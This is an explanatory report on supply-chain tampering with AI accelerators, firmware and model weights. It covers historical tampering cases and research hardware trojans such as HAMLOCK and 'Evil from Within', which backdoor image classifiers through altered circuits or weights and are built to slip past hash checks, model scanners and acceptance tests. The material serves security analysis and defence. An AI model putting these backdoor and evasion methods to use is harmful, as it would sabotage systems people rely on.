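# Supply-chain tampering with AI hardware and firmware, and changes in behaviour that come after a delay

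## What are AI components in hardware, and who can alter them before delivery?

Supply-chain tampering is the deliberate alteration of a product, such as a chip, a circuit board or preinstalled software, before it reaches its buyer. An AI system can be altered in many places because the model is a very large collection of numbers that depends on other parts to work. Any part that stores, transforms or runs a model is an AI component, including the accelerator chip, its firmware, the driver, the compiler and the model file. Different firms usually make these parts, often in different countries, and the buyer deals only with the last firm in the chain.

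Tampering is hardest to catch when the altered part works normally at first. A delayed switch is a hidden change in behaviour triggered by a time, a count or an event after delivery. A part with a delayed switch can pass the buyer's acceptance tests and misbehave months later.

### The layers of an AI machine

Large models run on accelerators, which are chips built to run neural networks quickly. Data centres usually use graphics processing units (GPUs). Phones and cameras often have a smaller neural processing unit (NPU), and some makers use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the customer can configure after manufacture.

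When someone switches on a server, firmware runs first. This is software stored in each device that starts and controls its hardware, below the operating system. The operating system then loads a driver, the program that passes work to the accelerator. A compiler has already translated the model into instructions for that type of chip. The driver copies those instructions into the accelerator's memory along with the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes. The accelerator's circuits then do the multiplications and additions. The server board also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets technicians manage the machine remotely.

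| Layer | What it does | What an altered version could read or change |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Store numbers and do arithmetic | Any weight, input or result that passes through the altered part of the chip |
| Firmware | Starts and controls a device | The device's settings, the code that loads next, the data the device passes on |
| BMC | Manages the server board | Firmware, start-up settings and, through them, the operating system |
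| Driver | Carries work to the accelerator and results back | Instructions, inputs, weights and results on the way |
| Compiler | Translates the model for one type of chip | The computation that the chip will carry out |
| Weights | Determine the model's answers | The answers only |

Everything in an upper layer generally passes through the layers below it, and the software above has only the information those layers provide. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker with full control of the host processor can potentially read what it sends to an accelerator without attacking the accelerator.

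The rule extends even to the BMC. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, describes it as a trusted component that allows remote control "even when the system is shut down". Neal Ziring of the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, called its firmware "highly privileged". NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports a test in which the company's security researchers took control of BMC firmware common in data-centre servers and used it to enter the host's operating system without a user's password. They also rewrote stored settings to turn off Secure Boot, the feature that lets only signed software start. They reported no attempt to alter a model, but control of the operating system gives access to the driver and the stored weights.

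Encryption can close some of these paths, since an accelerator can in principle prevent the host from accessing its memory. But it cannot protect against tampering with the chip itself, because data must be unencrypted while the chip computes with it, as Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. This draft standard, written for AI laboratories that expect attacks by states, warns that someone who can modify a chip during manufacture can install backdoors that "bypass all other security mechanisms". A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by whoever planted it.

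### From circuit design to owner

NVIDIA designs the best-known data-centre accelerators but runs no chip factory. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes a strategy of using outside suppliers for every phase of manufacturing. *SALTY* (2025), a paper on detecting malicious circuits, reports that Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom work in much the same way.

Chip companies often start with ready-made circuit blocks licensed from specialist vendors and build their own circuits around them. An engineer at a vendor could hide a hardware trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, in one of these blocks. Before manufacture, the chip company checks its design by simulating it, analysing the design code and proving mathematically that the circuit has certain properties. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, find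 that such methods scale poorly and generally cannot cover combinations of attacks.

The chip company's own designers have the same opportunity as the vendor, as does the supplier of the design software that turns an engineer's description of a circuit into a finished layout. Review by colleagues is the main safeguard at this stage, because the manufacturer usually checks only that it can make the layout.

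The foundry is the factory that prints a chip's layout onto silicon wafers. TSMC and Samsung do this for NVIDIA. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the designer sends layout files to the foundry, which prepares masks from them and processes the wafers. Designers compose logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that come in a library. Someone with access to the files could replace one cell with another from the same library without disrupting production, and no software update could later remove the change.

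The finished chips are then tested, but it is not entirely clear who does the testing. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) assumes an honest designer who tests every chip that returns from a dishonest foundry. NVIDIA's annual report names contractors, including Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, that carry out "assembly, testing and packaging" of its final products. NVIDIA may well write the tests and audit the results, but some of the testing takes place at firms that also had the chance to alter the part.

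Packaging joins the chip to its housing and, in large accelerators, to memory that NVIDIA buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. A worker at this stage could substitute or add a chip, and the electrical test that follows mainly checks that the package works. During board assembly, a manufacturer solders the package to a circuit board, along with its power supply and the flash memory that holds firmware. Staff could fit a different component or load a different firmware image. The board's buyer normally powers it up, runs diagnostic programs and looks for visible faults.

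Firmware has its own supply chain. BMC firmware often comes from a specialist such as American Megatrends, whose code NVIDIA's researchers examined. A developer at such a firm could add hidden code before release, and a factory worker could load a different image. According to *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in neurotechnology, an attacker can also replace firmware during distribution or through a routine update, and the replacement can survive a factory reset. The usual check is a digital signature, which a well-designed device verifies before it accepts new code. A signature proves that the holder of the signing key approved the file, so it would stop the factory worker but not the developer, whose employer signs the altered code along with the rest.

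A server maker or system integrator then puts the boards into a machine, installs the operating system and driver, and sets the BMC's first passwords. Few earlier parties have such wide access to the software. Resellers and carriers have unsupervised time with the closed box. They could swap a unit for a counterfeit that looks identical, or open it and overwrite the firmware. The receiving clerk checks seals, serial numbers and the delivery note.

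When the machine arrives, an ordinary owner checks that it contains the parts ordered, reaches the promised speed and gives expected answers with a familiar model. Thiergart and colleagues also ask for tests for counterfeits, verification of where components came from, a review of configuration settings and physical inspection. They want the buyer to test a sample of accelerators before acceptance, to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that the chip refuses unsigned firmware and that it produces valid attestations, which are signed reports of the firmware and configuration it is running. These sample tests confirm that the advertised protections work, but a chip could pass all of them and still contain a function that nobody advertised.

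Many owners download model weights from a public repository instead of receiving them with the hardware. Whoever uploaded the file, or can replace it there, can alter the model, and inspecting the server will not reveal that they have this access.

### Trigger and payload

A camera in a car might read traffic signs using a small built-in accelerator, which runs a neural network that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "stop" or "speed limit 80". Someone in the supply chain could plant a backdoor that makes the camera return "speed limit 80" when a small red square is stuck on a stop sign. The red square is the trigger, the condition that activates the hidden behaviour. The wrong label is the payload, what the hidden behaviour does once activated. The camera still labels everything else on the road correctly, including stop signs without the square.

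Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, whose test material includes a standard set of traffic-sign pictures, write the altered picture as

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

where x is the original picture, δ is the pattern on the sticker, and m is a mask with the value 1 where the sticker covers the picture and 0 elsewhere. For x, the tampered camera gives the correct label y. For x′, it gives the label y<sub>t</sub> that the attacker chose. The attack success rate is the share of triggered pictures on which this happens. A test on ordinary pictures measures only the first behaviour, so a backdoored camera can score as well as a clean one.

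A trigger need not be visible. Lee and colleagues describe circuits that activate after a sequence of rare inputs, or after many accesses to the same memory address. Amgain and colleagues suggest one that activates after months of operation or in certain weather. If a trojan made the camera misread stop signs after 5,000 hours of use, even without a sticker, the camera would contain a delayed switch. The payload might instead leak data, drain the battery or stop the camera altogether.

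Several layers could cause the same misreading, and a passenger would notice only that the car did not stop. The cause could be altered weights, a compiler that changed the computation, or a trojan that changed the arithmetic. Tampered firmware could also corrupt the image before the network received it. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, lists interference with sensor processing among the effects of compromised firmware.

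### What tampering is not

An accidental vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker can use. NVIDIA's researchers found 18 in the BMC firmware they examined and wrote working exploits for nine. Nothing in their account suggests that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately, and American Megatrends patched them. A vulnerability does nothing until somebody exploits it, whereas a tampered part carries its payload from the start. The two can be hard to tell apart because a programmer who wants a way in can write a flaw that looks accidental.

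A counterfeit is a part sold as something it is not. *CIPHR* (2026), a paper on protecting chip designs, lists counterfeits and overproduction by a factory separately from trojans. The motive for counterfeiting and overproduction is usually money. A counterfeit camera chip may fail in hot weather but have no hidden behaviour. Swapping in a counterfeit becomes tampering when the person who makes the swap has also prepared the substitute to misbehave.

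Other attacks begin after installation and need no help from a supplier. In Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Lee and colleagues review one experiment that flipped about 20 chosen bits within 100 seconds, and another in which flipping 10 to 20 bits in the weights reduced a network to random guessing. The attacker needs some access to the working machine. Reloading clean weights repairs the damage if it is only in memory, but it does not remove a trojan in the silicon.

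### The camera and the data centre

The camera is an edge device, so it runs its model on the spot instead of sending pictures to a distant server. Because space and power are limited, its maker may order a chip designed for one known network. Amgain and colleagues point out that the camera company then hands the weights to the hardware firm, probably with a few sample pictures for checking performance, and that a dishonest firm can adjust the weights and shape the circuits to match them. A company that trained its own model will tend to trust it, and Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible to verify the weights inside the delivered chip.

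Many of the models a data-centre accelerator will run have not been trained when it leaves the foundry, so the foundry cannot aim a circuit at a particular neuron in them. NVIDIA's annual report describes one programmable architecture for markets that range from games to cars, and Amgain and colleagues exclude general-purpose GPUs from the scope of their attack. Lee and colleagues point out that neural networks differ in structure and numerical precision, whereas ciphers follow public standards, so an attacker's prior knowledge of the model matters a lot.

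This makes it harder to build a precise payload into a server chip, but it does not protect functions that every model relies on, such as memory isolation or firmware signature checks. Firmware, drivers and compilers are also more exposed than the silicon, because they keep changing after a model is in use and whoever controls an update can tailor it to that model.

### What each attacker would need

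An attacker needs access to the part, enough knowledge to make a change with the intended effect, and a way to get the change through the next party's checks. To trigger a backdoor like the one in the camera, someone must also put the sticker on the sign.

A malicious supplier already has access and knows its product better than its customers do, but it may not know where the part will end up or which model it will run. It also depends on everyone involved staying silent, and it risks its whole business if a customer finds the change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a backdoor inserted at the design, packaging or foundry stage spreads through an entire production run. The supplier therefore reaches many targets, but inspectors also have many affected units they could examine.

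Dorschel and colleagues argue that a single rogue employee with access to the layout files could swap cells without help from the rest of the foundry. That person would still have to understand the design well enough to pick the right cells, and get the altered file past any comparisons the firm makes.

An interceptor can alter design files or shipped hardware. Altering the files requires breaking into the transfer between designer and foundry, or into the foundry's file storage. Altering the hardware requires a shipment, time alone with it, a substitute part or a firmware image that the device will accept, and seals that look untouched afterwards. An attacker who intercepts a shipment knows the target from the delivery address, which the foundry may not. Sampling is a weak defence against this attack. If one accelerator in a delivery of 1,000 is altered and the buyer inspects 20 at random,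 the chance of picking it is 2 per cent.

How seriously a buyer should take the risk of tampering depends on who might attack them. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks have not been widely observed on AI accelerators in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that hardware backdoors are not necessarily a concern in most security situations, but become highly relevant when states must trust each other's data centres. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. An attacker with those resources could afford to place an employee at a supplier, or to buy the supplier.

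## Has tampering of this kind happened?

Suppliers and intruders have altered cars, pagers and cheap Android devices before delivery, and someone put hidden locks into the software of Polish trains. No publicly confirmed case involves an AI accelerator, so claims about AI parts rest mostly on analogy. Some of the best-known reports of tampering are allegations for which nobody has produced a physical example.

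### Trains that would not start

In 2016 Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional rail operator in south-western Poland, bought eleven Impuls trains from the manufacturer Newag. Each train needed a major overhaul at a million kilometres. The warranty had expired, so the operator held a tender, and SPS, an independent workshop, beat Newag and a third bidder. *Breaking DRM in Polish trains*, a talk by Redford, q3k and MrTick at a German hacker congress, describes what followed in 2022. SPS took a train apart, sent components to their makers and reassembled it. The cab display showed that the train was ready to go, and the brakes released when the driver pushed the lever forward, but the train did not move. A second train failed in the same way, and so did trains that another workshop was servicing for another operator.

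SPS hired the three speakers, who belong to Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers. They copied the software from the trains' control computers and decompiled it, translating the machine code back into a form people can read. In August 2022 they got the first train moving. They concluded that the software contained deliberate locks. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Say Manufacturer's Repair DRM Killed Train's Power, Broke Compressor* summarises their account of the payloads, which cut the train's power or disabled a compressor.

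The triggers were more varied. Woźniak's *Newag admits* describes locks that depended on whether GPS placed the train in areas covering the yards of independent workshops. Another condition was that the train had stood still for more than 21 days, as a train in overhaul usually does. One train, 31WE-015, locked itself every year from 21 to 30 November and again from 21 to 31 December. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021. The pattern looks like a programming mistake. A programmer who wanted a permanent lock from 21 November, but tested separately for "day 21 or later" and "month 11 or later", would have produced these dates.

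In its white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna* (2025) ("Is Polish rail safe?"), Newag denies ever adding anything meant to cause failures or to stop competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that it had no motive, since maintenance brings in about 5 per cent of its business and breakdowns hurt its reputation. It blames SPS for taking on the work without a licence for the control software, and suggests that unauthorised tampering caused the faults. It also reports that the Polish antitrust office declined to open a case in 2022 because the office regarded the complaint as a private dispute.

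Several facts count against the tampering explanation. Newag's own chronology records that in June 2022 the operator reported faults that had appeared on two trains before they went for overhaul. Newag has also changed its position on the researchers. In 2023 it suggested that competitors had interfered with the software, but Woźniak reports that in its later lawsuit it accepted that Dragon Sector had installed no modified software. The researchers had changed only stored settings, because new software would have required recertifying the trains, and they left 31WE-015 locked for the same reason.

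The cab displays, which run on a separate system, apparently showed a copyright warning whenever a train moved after standing for more than 21 days. Newag cites these warnings as proof that the researchers knew they were infringing its rights. When Woźniak asked what triggered the warnings, Newag's spokesman replied that the company did not know because it was not the author. It seems unlikely that two separate systems came to use the same 21-day limit by accident.

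According to q3k in *We've not been trained for this*, operators also told a parliamentary group that they had paid Newag more than 20,000 euros to unlock a single train, which took ten minutes. Newag describes such work as restoring the integrity of the system.

There is good evidence that the locks exist. Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, received the findings in December 2022 and thought there was a strong chance they were right, according to press reports relayed by Gizmodo. Who wrote the locks is still disputed. Newag sued SPS and the researchers for almost six million złoty (about 1.4 million euros), and the first hearing took place in Warsaw on 28 August 2024. The suit is mainly about copyright and unfair competition, so a judgment might not settle who wrote the locks. Krechetov and Savenkova reported that SPS was preparing a counterclaim for the downtime. By the end of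 2024, q3k counted six official investigations, two of them criminal. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau's *Inspection of the contract for the supply of electric multiple units* announces a public inquiry into 17 trains that another Polish region ordered from Newag in 2016.

If the locks were present at delivery in 2017, they stayed inactive for about five years. An acceptance test would have had little chance of finding them, since a new train has not covered a million kilometres or spent a month in a rival's yard. The operator noticed only because the payload was so crude. Had the software made the trains slightly less efficient, SPS would have had no reason to hire anyone. Tampered firmware that changed a few of a model's answers would be closer to that slight loss of efficiency than to the locks.

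### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel software is the best-documented example of a product that behaved properly only under test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described it in a notice of violation in September 2015. The software monitored steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. An official emissions test follows a published sequence of speeds on rollers, so the software could recognise a test from these readings. During a test, it ran the emission controls in full. On the road it weakened them, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

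The first of these cars were from model year 2009. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014, when they published measurements from portable instruments fitted to cars driven on ordinary roads. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted the truth only when regulators refused to approve its 2016 models, and in March 2017 it pleaded guilty in a US court to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements.

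According to the facts Volkswagen accepted in its plea agreement, its engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which wore out parts of the exhaust system. They changed the software to recognise tests more accurately by using the angle of the steering wheel, and from 2014 they also installed the new version in existing cars during servicing. Volkswagen told customers that the update was an improvement. A supplier that controls updates can therefore correct a flawed trigger after delivery, which matters much more for firmware and drivers than for silicon.

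Volkswagen itself, rather than an intruder in its supply chain, was responsible for the software. By the company's own count, about 11 million vehicles worldwide carried it, and years passed before an outsider noticed. This weakens the idea that a large supplier could never keep such a secret. It does not show that anyone has built an accelerator that recognises a benchmark. But like the emissions test, the usual diagnostic programs for accelerators are public, and a dishonest designer could study them as Volkswagen's engineers studied that test.

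### Android boxes with malware on arrival

BADBOX is the clearest established case of altered firmware in new consumer devices. In January 2023 Daniel Milisic, a Canadian who had bought a cheap Android television box online, found that it was contacting servers associated with malware. HUMAN Security, an American firm that investigates online fraud, bought more such devices and published its findings that October. The firm had seen signs of infection on at least 74,000 phones, tablets and television boxes. Someone had added a backdoor to the firmware after the devices were made and before they reached resellers.

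Once a buyer connected an infected box to the internet, the backdoor contacted a remote server and downloaded further code. The operators used the boxes to fake clicks on advertisements and to route other people's traffic through the owner's home connection, and they could change the payload at any time. Someone who examined the box before it went online would have found at most the downloader, with no sign of what the box would later do.

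Government agencies have confirmed that some devices were sold with malware already installed. In December 2024 Germany's federal office for information security, the BSI, blocked communication between the malware's operators and up to 30,000 devices in the country, including digital picture frames. In every case it knew of, the malware was present at purchase. In June 2025 the FBI warned about a successor, BADBOX 2.0, and noted that some devices were infected later, through apps that the owner had to download during set-up. A month later Google sued 25 defendants over a network that it estimated at more than 10 million devices. Google could not name the defendants, so there is no response from them to consider.

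In an earlier case, such code entered phones' factory firmware without the phone makers' knowledge. Google explained in 2019 that some makers had sent their complete system software to an outside vendor to add a feature such as face unlock. The vendor returned it infected with a family of malware called Triada, and the makers installed it on new phones. Server makers also combine firmware from several firms, so a similar handover could let malware into a BMC or an accelerator board. However, most of the known BADBOX devices were cheap, unbranded products without Google's certification, and a data-centre operator who buys from an established server maker relies on different suppliers.

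### Altered hardware

The trains, cars and television boxes carried malicious software. Confirmed alterations to physical parts are rarer, and the most striking case involved pagers and hand-held radios rather than computers. In September 2024 thousands of pagers belonging to members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah exploded within minutes of each other, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. The attacks killed dozens of people and injured thousands. Israeli agents had hidden explosives in the batteries and sold the devices through front companies. In November 2024 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office confirmed that he had approved the operation. The pagers had worked normally for months before they exploded, and two former Israeli agents told the American broadcaster CBS that Hezbollah had bought the radios ten years earlier.

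A state can evidently create a supplier, sell working devices to a suspicious customer and wait years before using them. But the attackers did not have to alter a chip's logic, and they did not need to know what the device was computing for their payload to work. Altering an accelerator's logic or knowing what it is computing would be much harder.

The most famous allegation about servers remains unproven. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that agents of the Chinese military had added tiny chips to motherboards at factories working for Supermicro, an American server maker. According to the magazine, which relied on 17 unnamed sources, the altered boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and investigators had found them in 2015. If the report was right, the tampering was close to the kind an AI laboratory has most reason to fear, because a chip on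 a server board could reach the BMC.

Supermicro, Apple and Amazon rejected the story in unusually specific terms. Apple wrote that it had never found malicious chips in any server. It said it had found an infected driver on a single Supermicro machine in one of its laboratories in 2016, and had judged the infection to be an accident. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. In December 2018 Supermicro announced that an outside firm had tested a sample of its boards, including the type in the article, and had found no malicious hardware. *Bloomberg* stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, which Supermicro again rejected.

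A clean sample cannot rule out alterations to a few boards intended for chosen customers. But in the eight years since the story appeared, nobody has publicly shown an altered board, even though boards are durable and outside experts could examine one. The story therefore supports little more than the claim that such an attack is conceivable.

### A hidden function in a military-grade chip

Physical evidence does exist for the ProASIC3, a type of FPGA that Microsemi made and sold for military and industrial use. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs published *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*. They found undocumented commands and a secret key by sending commands to the chip's test port, which engineers use for programming and fault-finding, and measuring tiny variations in the chip's power consumption.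 They reported that anyone with the key and physical access to the chip could switch off some of its protections and read or change the stored design.

The paper does not support early press reports that blamed China. Skorobogatov thought that the chip's original designer, Actel, which Microsemi later bought, had put the function there. Microsemi replied that it had designed no feature for circumventing a customer's security. It said that it disabled its internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis in all the chips it shipped, and that nobody could enter this facility on a programmed chip without the customer's passcode.

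Both sides agree that the chip contained an internal test facility, and they disagree about whether an outsider could reach it and whether it should be called a backdoor. Amgain and colleagues cite the chip as a documented silicon backdoor and do not mention Microsemi's reply. They use it to argue that attackers could carry out the attack they describe on AI chips, but the chip is weak evidence for this. An undocumented test function, even a weakly protected one, shows that a chip can ship with powerful functions that customers know nothing about, but not that anyone secretly added a circuit to change the results of a computation.

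From the day the chip left the factory, the function responded to anyone who held the key, with no date or count needed to trigger it. The practical danger to a buyer may be much the same whether the way in was created maliciously or for convenience, because an attacker can use it either way.

### China's questions about the H20

Only one prominent accusation concerns an AI accelerator directly. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain what it called backdoor security risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for Chinese customers to comply with US export limits. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry location tracking, and said that unnamed American AI experts had described NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown as mature.

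NVIDIA answered that its chips contain no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they also contain no kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. He argued that adding one would be "a gift to hackers", because criminals and hostile states could find and use it too.

The accusation counts only as an allegation. The regulator published no suspicious firmware, network traffic or circuit images. It inferred what the chip might already contain from what American politicians wanted, but a proposal for future chips is poor evidence about existing ones. The summons also came about two weeks after NVIDIA announced that it expected to resume H20 sales in China, during a long trade dispute in which both governments had reasons to discourage reliance on the other's technology.

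NVIDIA's denial is limited evidence, because a company with a secret function would deny it too. Reber's point about hackers is a good reason not to build a kill switch, but it doesn't prove that none exists. Few customers can check a modern accelerator themselves, so a government that distrusts the supplier may find no denial convincing, even if the chip has no secret function.

### Counterfeits

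Fraud is a far more common reason for altering hardware than sabotage. In May 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment. According to the US Justice Department, suppliers in China and Hong Kong had modified older, cheaper devices to look like new, expensive ones. Some contained added components that bypassed Cisco's checks on software licences and hardware authenticity. The equipment reached hospitals, schools and the US military. Many units failed or malfunctioned, but prosecutors described a scheme to make money and did not allege spying.

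The case is relevant to AI machines because the counterfeiters altered circuit boards, defeated an authenticity check and got the goods into sensitive buildings through ordinary sales channels. A saboteur would need to do the same and also add a payload.

Evidence about counterfeit AI chips is thinner. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, warns that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels, and high prices give sellers a reason to relabel older accelerators. A buyer who receives one will probably notice poor speed or missing memory before any hidden behaviour. Osborne also cites an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers flipped a single bit in a GPU's memory and reduced a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent. That was a laboratory Rowhammer attack on an untampered chip, and anyone who measured the model's accuracy again would notice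 such a large drop.

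## How can a backdoor be hidden in an AI chip?

Researchers have designed several trojans for AI accelerators and run a few of them on programmable chips. Their experiments are good evidence of what a hidden circuit could do to a model, but much weaker evidence that nobody could find it.

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) was the first paper to apply the idea to neural networks. In its scenario, a company designs a chip with a trained network permanently built in and sends the design to a dishonest factory. The factory can work out the whole network from the design, but it has none of the company's training or test data. A neural network computes in layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on the result, called its activation. The factory chooses one picture, works out which neurons most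 affect the network's answer to it, and adds circuits that change those neurons' activations when the chip receives that picture.

In a seven-layer network that read handwritten digits, the attacker needed to change an average of 0.03 per cent of the neurons in the fifth layer, or about two out of 5,880, to cause a wrong answer, and about 23 to cause a particular wrong answer. The network's answers to the ordinary test pictures did not change. Clements and Lao tested the attack by altering a software model running on GPUs. They only sketched the circuits and did not build a chip. Their trojan also responded to a single picture, whereas a sticker on a stop sign has to work in any photograph of the sign.

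### Replacing weights inside the chip

A chip manufacturer cannot design a circuit to target specific neurons in a model that hasn't been trained yet. In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) solved this problem by leaving model-specific data out of the trojan at first.

In this attack, someone with access to the chip's design adds a small memory and circuitry that can replace a model's incoming weights with stored ones. The chip leaves the factory with this memory blank and computes everything correctly. Once the chip is in use, the attacker copies the model from a device, calculates the smallest set of weight changes that would give it a backdoor, and loads the changed weights into the added memory. The chip then uses them in place of the originals whenever it runs that model, but still runs every other model correctly.

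The swap is possible because an accelerator rarely has room for a whole model. It fetches weights from the machine's main memory one batch at a time. The trojan sits in the unit that fetches them. It identifies the batches to change by their memory addresses and alters them just before the arithmetic begins.

Checking the model file does not reveal this attack, because the weights are altered only inside the accelerator, while the file and the copy in main memory stay intact. An owner can calculate a hash of the file, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and compare it with the hash that the developer published, but the two will match. A scanner that searches the model for backdoors will also find nothing, because it examines an unaltered copy.

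The researchers added their trojan to a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, a maker of FPGAs, and ran it on one of the company's chips. The model classified German traffic signs. The payload made it read a stop sign with a sticker as a right-of-way sign. Since a real attacker might not have the training pictures, the researchers instead used 30 photographs they took of stop signs in their own city.

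The sticker covered 6.25 per cent of the picture, and the trojan replaced 30 weights. Warnecke and colleagues give this as 0.069 per cent of the model's parameters, but that seems to be the share of the last layer, which has about 44,000 weights. The share of the whole network would be far smaller. The trojan increased the accelerator's circuitry by 0.24 per cent and did not slow its calculations.

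On the chip, the attack success rate was 78 per cent with 30 replaced weights and levelled off at 83 per cent with up to 100, although the paper's summary describes the manipulation as reliable. In software, replacing seven weights had been enough for a 90 per cent success rate. The difference comes from quantisation, which rounds weights to a small set of values so that a model needs less computing power. Quantisation also helped to hide the attack, because an owner who noticed a drop in accuracy could attribute it to the rounding. Quantisation alone reduced the clean model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 97.4 to 94.5 per cent, and the backdoored model scored about 94 per cent.

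A smaller sticker makes the attack harder. When the sticker covered only 1 per cent of the picture, the attack needed 617 changed weights instead of seven to reach the same success rate in software. The attacker must therefore choose between a sticker that people may notice and a larger trojan.

The attack's main weakness is that it needs access at two stages. Someone must get the circuit into the design before manufacture, and someone must later reach a device in use, copy its model and load the new weights, perhaps in a repair workshop or through a remote update. Warnecke and colleagues consider this realistic for states and multinational corporations, and they point out that different people could do the two jobs. The delay also helps the attacker, because every car of one type could carry the empty trojan while only a few chosen cars receive the weights. Tests on any other car would show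 normal behaviour.

The experiment was less realistic about the second stage than about the first. The researchers used an FPGA, so they could load their altered weights by installing a new configuration file. Most mass-produced accelerators have fixed circuits, so an attacker would have to build in a hidden mechanism for loading the weights. The test design had no such mechanism, so the 0.24 per cent figure doesn't include one. The researchers also acknowledge that someone who can replace an FPGA's configuration in the field could add the whole trojan at that point, which would make an accomplice in the supply chain unnecessary.

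### Splitting the backdoor between model and chip

HAMLOCK, which Amgain and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, is an attack by a supplier who prepares both the chip and the weights that will run on it, as in the car camera example. The supplier puts half of the backdoor in each, and neither half does harm alone. The attack does not require a later visit to the device.

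The attacker adjusts one neuron in the model so that an unusually high activation signals that the sticker is in the picture. The rest of the network depends very little on that neuron, so the model on its own still reads the stop sign correctly. The chip's part of the backdoor consists of two small circuits. One checks a few bits of the neuron's activation. If the value is high enough, the other adds a large amount to the score for the attacker's label. The chip always reports the label with the highest score, so it reports the attacker's.

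In the notation of the camera example, let f be the altered model on an honest chip and f<sub>HT</sub> the same model on the tampered one. Both label ordinary pictures correctly, but they differ when the sticker appears:

f(x′) = y, but f<sub>HT</sub>(x′) = y<sub>t</sub>

Anyone who tests the model on a trusted computer will see correct answers even if they happen to use the right sticker.

Amgain and colleagues tried this on four standard image datasets. They also built a version that uses three neurons in different layers, because a careful inspector might notice a single odd neuron in the first layer. The table gives the range across the networks they tested.

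| Pictures | Largest loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures (percentage points) | Attack success, honest chip | Attack success, tampered chip, one neuron | Attack success, tampered chip, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.4 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1.0 | 0–0.2% | 100% | 97% |
| Small photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 1.8 | 0.5–0.6% | 100% | 94–96% |
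| Photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | 2.8 | 0.1% | 100% | 93–97% |

The researchers give the largest loss of accuracy as 2.6 points, on ImageNet. That is correct for the version with one neuron, but their detailed results include a loss of 2.8 points with three. An owner could notice a loss of this size, but quantisation reduced the accuracy of the clean traffic-sign model in the Xilinx experiment by about as much.

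Scanners for backdoored models performed poorly. Two of them flagged none of the altered models, but they also missed a conventional backdoor used for comparison, so their failure is weak evidence that HAMLOCK is harder to detect. Two other detectors, which look for triggered pictures rather than altered models, provide stronger evidence. They caught between 81 and 100 per cent of the pictures that triggered the conventional backdoor, but did no better than guessing when HAMLOCK's model ran on an untampered chip. Retraining the model did not remove the signal either, because the model already labels the triggered pictures correctly and retraining has no error to correct.

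Unlike the Xilinx attack, HAMLOCK changes the weights, so a hash check could in principle detect it. But the owner may be unable to read the weights inside the chip, and if they downloaded a model that someone had already altered, its hash will match that of the altered file on the download page.

### The limits of the HAMLOCK tests

The researchers describe the hardware half as undetectable, mainly because it is so small. The added circuits occupy 71 square micrometres for one neuron and 100 for three, whatever chip they are in, so the percentage overhead depends heavily on the size of the chip. In the largest of the three accelerator designs, they add less than 0.01 per cent to the area and about 0.01 per cent to the power. The figure of "as low as 0.01%" in the paper's summary is for this design. In the smallest design, which uses only 0.7 milliwatts, the three-neuron trojan adds 0.1 per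 cent to the area and 3.4 per cent to the power.

All these numbers are estimates from design software for a chip that nobody manufactured. They also assume a 45-nanometre process, which dates from the late 2000s. A newer process may change the percentages little, because it would shrink the trojan and the rest of the chip together. The choice of process matters more for the claim that normal differences between chips would hide the trojan, because those differences vary with the process. Only measurements on real chips could show how large a trojan they would hide.

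Amgain and colleagues ran no hardware tests. They argue that a tester could never try enough inputs to find the trigger by luck, and that measuring the chip's power use precisely enough would probably require special sensors inside it. These are good reasons to expect the trojan to be hard to detect, but they don't establish that it is undetectable. For example, a tester can image a chip's circuits without activating the trigger.

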